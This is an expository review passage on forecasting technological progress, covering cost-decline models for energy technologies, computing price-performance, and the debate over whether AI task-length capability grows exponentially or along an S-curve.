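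They set out three scenarios to 2070. Fossil fuels disappear by about 2050 in the fast transition and by about 2070 in the slow one. In the third scenario, no transition, the energy system stays much as it is for decades. For each scenario they simulated many possible cost paths, added up the spending and discounted it to the present. The fast transition was cheaper than no transition in about 80 percent of cases. Its expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and $5 trillion at 5 percent, not counting avoided climate damage. The slow transition saved less because spending on fossil fuels stayed high for longer.

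Way and colleagues' results differ from those of earlier energy models mostly because their technology costs are lower. They examined 2,905 earlier projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. They blame limits that modellers impose, such as floors below which a technology's cost can never fall. Solar costs had already fallen below several of these floors.

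Gambhir (2021) argues for some caution about limits, since shortages of materials or physical ceilings on efficiency could slow a technology that has improved steadily so far. Way and colleagues reply that they know of no empirical evidence for floor costs. This lack of evidence is a good reason to reject the particular floors modellers chose, but it doesn't show that costs can fall indefinitely. Their 95 percent range for solar electricity in 2050, $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in the fast transition, depends on past trends continuing for three decades, longer than any horizon in the hindcasts.

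Way and colleagues also fixed the amount of each technology in advance, so the 80 percent is not the probability that a fast transition will happen. They argue that small errors grow when a model lets costs and deployment determine each other. *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, described in the paper as a supplement to their work, instead simulates the feedback between falling costs and growing use.

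Another criticism is that the forecasts use one learning curve for the whole world. *The structure of technological learning* finds that forecasts for electrolysers change substantially with assumptions about how much regions and designs learn from one another, even at the same learning rate. Error bars based on past volatility don't include this uncertainty. It matters most for electrolysers, which Way and colleagues already found the hardest to forecast of their four main technologies. Way and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they replaced Wright's law with Moore's, so the question of cause and effect from the wartime studies matters less here.

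In the 2025 review, Lafond still treats time-series models of cost as the core of the Oxford research. The review also cites unfinished work, including national forecasts of renewable energy costs, which could address part of the objection to global curves, and a study of how technologies spread. That study has since been completed as *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts production, with error bars, using S-curves, in which growth is exponential at first and then levels off. The median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90 percent range is 18,000 to 290,000. A cost forecast based on Wright's law has to include this uncertainty about production as well as the uncertainty about cost.

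## What the research supports in forecasting computing and AI

Moore's law began with computer chips, but over long periods computing has not improved at a constant yearly rate. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues studied information technology using Koh and Magee's data on storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each measured with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and the two for speed run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

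Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting points and fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case. If y is performance and t is time, then

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes e^(α + βt), which has a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69·|λ| years every year. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so progress was faster than exponential.

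A doubling time that keeps shrinking at this pace eventually reaches zero, at which point the formula gives infinite performance. That is impossible, so this kind of growth has to break down first. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted the data about as well, as did a curve proposed by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The three curves nearly coincide over the historical data but diverge widely in the following decades. Nagy and colleagues could reject the simple exponential but could not choose among the three, and they warned that a good fit to the past may not predict the future.

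The result is a good reason not to extend one growth rate over a century, but a much weaker reason to forecast further acceleration, because some parts of computing had already slowed. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) found that computations per dollar were still improving exponentially, but processor clock speeds had stopped doing so in 2004 and memory per dollar was improving more slowly than before. Hard disk prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011, and were comparatively flat for the next few years. In a random walk model, the setback from such an event is permanent, which fits the disk data better than a quick return to trend.

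### Ten years of cheaper computing

The error formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on 53 technologies shows how uncertain a ten-year computing forecast should be. Their transistor series has 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. The median forecast is that the cost of a transistor falls by a factor of e^5, or about 148. With θ at 0.63, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.15, equivalent to a factor of 3.2. The one-standard-deviation range is a fall of about 47-fold to 470-fold, and the 95 percent range is about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. This example uses historical data and is not a forecast for today's chips.

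The research organisation Epoch AI estimates current performance per dollar by dividing the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Ten years at 49 percent would give a 54-fold improvement, near the bottom of the transistor range. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49 percent a year.

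The recent series is short and uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With only three yearly changes (m = 3), the term τ + τ²/m for a ten-year forecast is 43, compared with 12.7 for the transistor series, so the error variance would be more than three times as large even with the same volatility. Epoch AI's figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets and prices that include Nvidia's high profit margin. As in the Santa Fe price series, a fall in that margin would look like technical progress.

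Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in AI training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute (total number of calculations) used to train leading language models grows by a factor of 5 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute and better price-performance for about a quarter. The Santa Fe methods can forecast improvements in price-performance, but the growth in spending depends on how much companies are willing and able to spend.

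The choice between Wright's and Moore's laws also affects chip forecasts. The total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If cumulative capacity grows at the same rate, Sahal's identity gives an exponent of 0.44 and a learning rate of about 26 percent, close to the figure for solar modules. Wright's law implies that a slump in chip sales would slow the fall in prices, but three years of data aren't enough to test this.

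### Uses of the Santa Fe papers in AI forecasting

The Santa Fe work has few documented uses in AI forecasting, and most are only citations. The most direct use is by Muehlhauser and Rieber, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. They cited the 2013 paper as evidence that exponential trends are surprisingly common, and used memory and disk prices from the Performance Curve Database to show that not every such trend lasts.

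In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) wrote that AI research lacked models that relate progress to time or effort and can be extrapolated, and cited the 2013 paper as an example of such a model. Brundage warned that the right measures of AI progress, and the variables that drive it, would be hard to find. Brundage also proposed treating hardware as a separate variable, partly because Katja Grace had found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better hardware did.

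*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists the 2013 paper among its sources. Muehlhauser put very little weight on hardware trends for predicting when machines would match people at most jobs, because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude and a better algorithm can make up for slower hardware. Muehlhauser's own 70 percent interval ran from 10 to 120 years. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) also lists the 2013 paper in its bibliography.

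AI Impacts (2019), a project that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. It called a jump of ten years substantial and one of a hundred years large. Its researchers then judged case by case whether the earlier trend had been steady enough for the jump to be a real departure. Farmer and Lafond's formula could have supplied a numerical standard, since it gives the probability of a deviation of any size.

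*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, belongs to a different tradition, which forecasts capability from the amount of compute. It draws on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. Chip performance per dollar improves more slowly, doubling every 1.7 years, so a forecast of hardware alone would miss much of the progress.

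*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) likens AI scaling laws to Wright's law, with units of training text in place of aircraft built. A model's error falls as a power of the resources used to train it, just as a product's cost falls as a power of the total number made. But Wright's law covers an industry's total output over many years, during which methods change, while a scaling law compares training runs of different sizes that usually use the same method. So the regularity of scaling laws is not evidence that the AI industry as a whole will improve at a predictable rate.

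There is little sign that anyone has used the 2016 error formula to put a range on a forecast of AI capability.

### Finding a unit of AI progress

The Santa Fe tests used the cost of a defined unit, but most measures of AI progress are not unit costs. The nearest equivalent is the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this price fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year for leading models. That is a drift of −1.6 to −2.3 in Farmer and Lafond's terms, about 1.9 to 2.7 times the −0.84 for DNA sequencing. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so forecasts of AI prices would probably have very wide error bars.

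The measure also doesn't cover when models will gain abilities that none has yet, which is what most people want to forecast. An ability has no price until some model has it. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best available performance can get more expensive while every older level gets cheaper.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This figure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit. However, a longer task is a different kind of product, so the time horizon doesn't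 track the cost of a single product over time.

The series are also short. Six yearly changes are enough to apply the random-walk formula, but almost half of the variance in a forecast five years ahead would come from uncertainty about the drift. With two yearly changes, the share would be 71 percent. These figures assume that AI capability behaves like the technologies in the database, which nobody has tested.

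### Does capability depend on time or on compute?

A simple extrapolation of METR's trend treats time as the driver, as Moore's law does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced time with compute. They assumed that task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Because task length and compute had both grown at steady rates, they inferred that

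future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length / past growth in compute)

The ratio in brackets corresponds to m/g in Sahal's identity, although Whitfill and colleagues took their model from growth economics. It has the same weakness, because when both quantities grow steadily, the data can't show that one drives the other.

Whitfill and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms, so compute varies while the state of knowledge stays fixed. Task length rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the model and benchmark groups, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers did not consider the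 evidence decisive.

This comparison supports the first assumption, that more training compute lets AI systems do longer tasks, but it doesn't test the second, that algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. In a variant that includes research staff, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. Neither version includes a separate time trend, which accounted for a third to three-fifths of the fall in costs in the wartime data. If algorithms also improve for reasons unrelated to compute, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI by less than the model predicts. The model also leaves out any speedup from AI systems doing the research themselves.

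The choice matters greatly for long forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the simple trend predicts. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. As of November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, so the slowdown that could separate the two explanations had not happened yet.

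### Exponential or S-curve?

Both forecasts assume that growth continues in some form. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had been the best of their time and put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. They also fitted a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for step-by-step reasoning. In that model, the language curve reached its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless a new breakthrough started another curve.

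The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in task length, so the few newest models dominate their fit, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of task length. They also had too few models to test the curve on data not used to fit it. In the 2013 hindcasts, laws with additional constants fitted the past well but forecast badly, which is a reason for caution about the S-curve. Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

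Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model already no longer fit the curve. He accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that this is no reason to expect the end now. Official forecasters made that mistake for years by predicting that solar installations were about to level off. Alexander recommends assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it has so far. If AI's trend began in 2019, the median estimate would be seven more years, and the chance that it ends within two years would be 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

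Later data favour Alexander on the specific forecast. According to the newsletter heeki, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every four months, faster than the seven months METR originally estimated. This counts against an inflection in June 2025, but an S-curve with a later inflection would still fit the data.

Neither side relies on the Santa Fe research, although it bears on the dispute. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Farmer and Lafond's point that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves that later data do not support. However, AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 18 plateaus in eleven data series. The periods of progress lasted from 5 to 78 years, averaging 20. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and Farmer and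 Lafond left out technologies that were not improving, so neither collection gives a reliable rate at which trends end. Still, seven years of steady growth is not unusually long.

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI describes this number as abstract and models the score on each benchmark as an S-curve function of it. The same progress can therefore look like a straight line on the index, an S-curve on one benchmark and an exponential in task length. Unit costs are less affected by this problem because dollars per watt have a meaning independent of any model.

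The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year. Reasoning training thus changed the drift, which is constant in the random-walk model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index by mid-November 2026. Comparing their scores with the earlier trend requires some care, because Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November.
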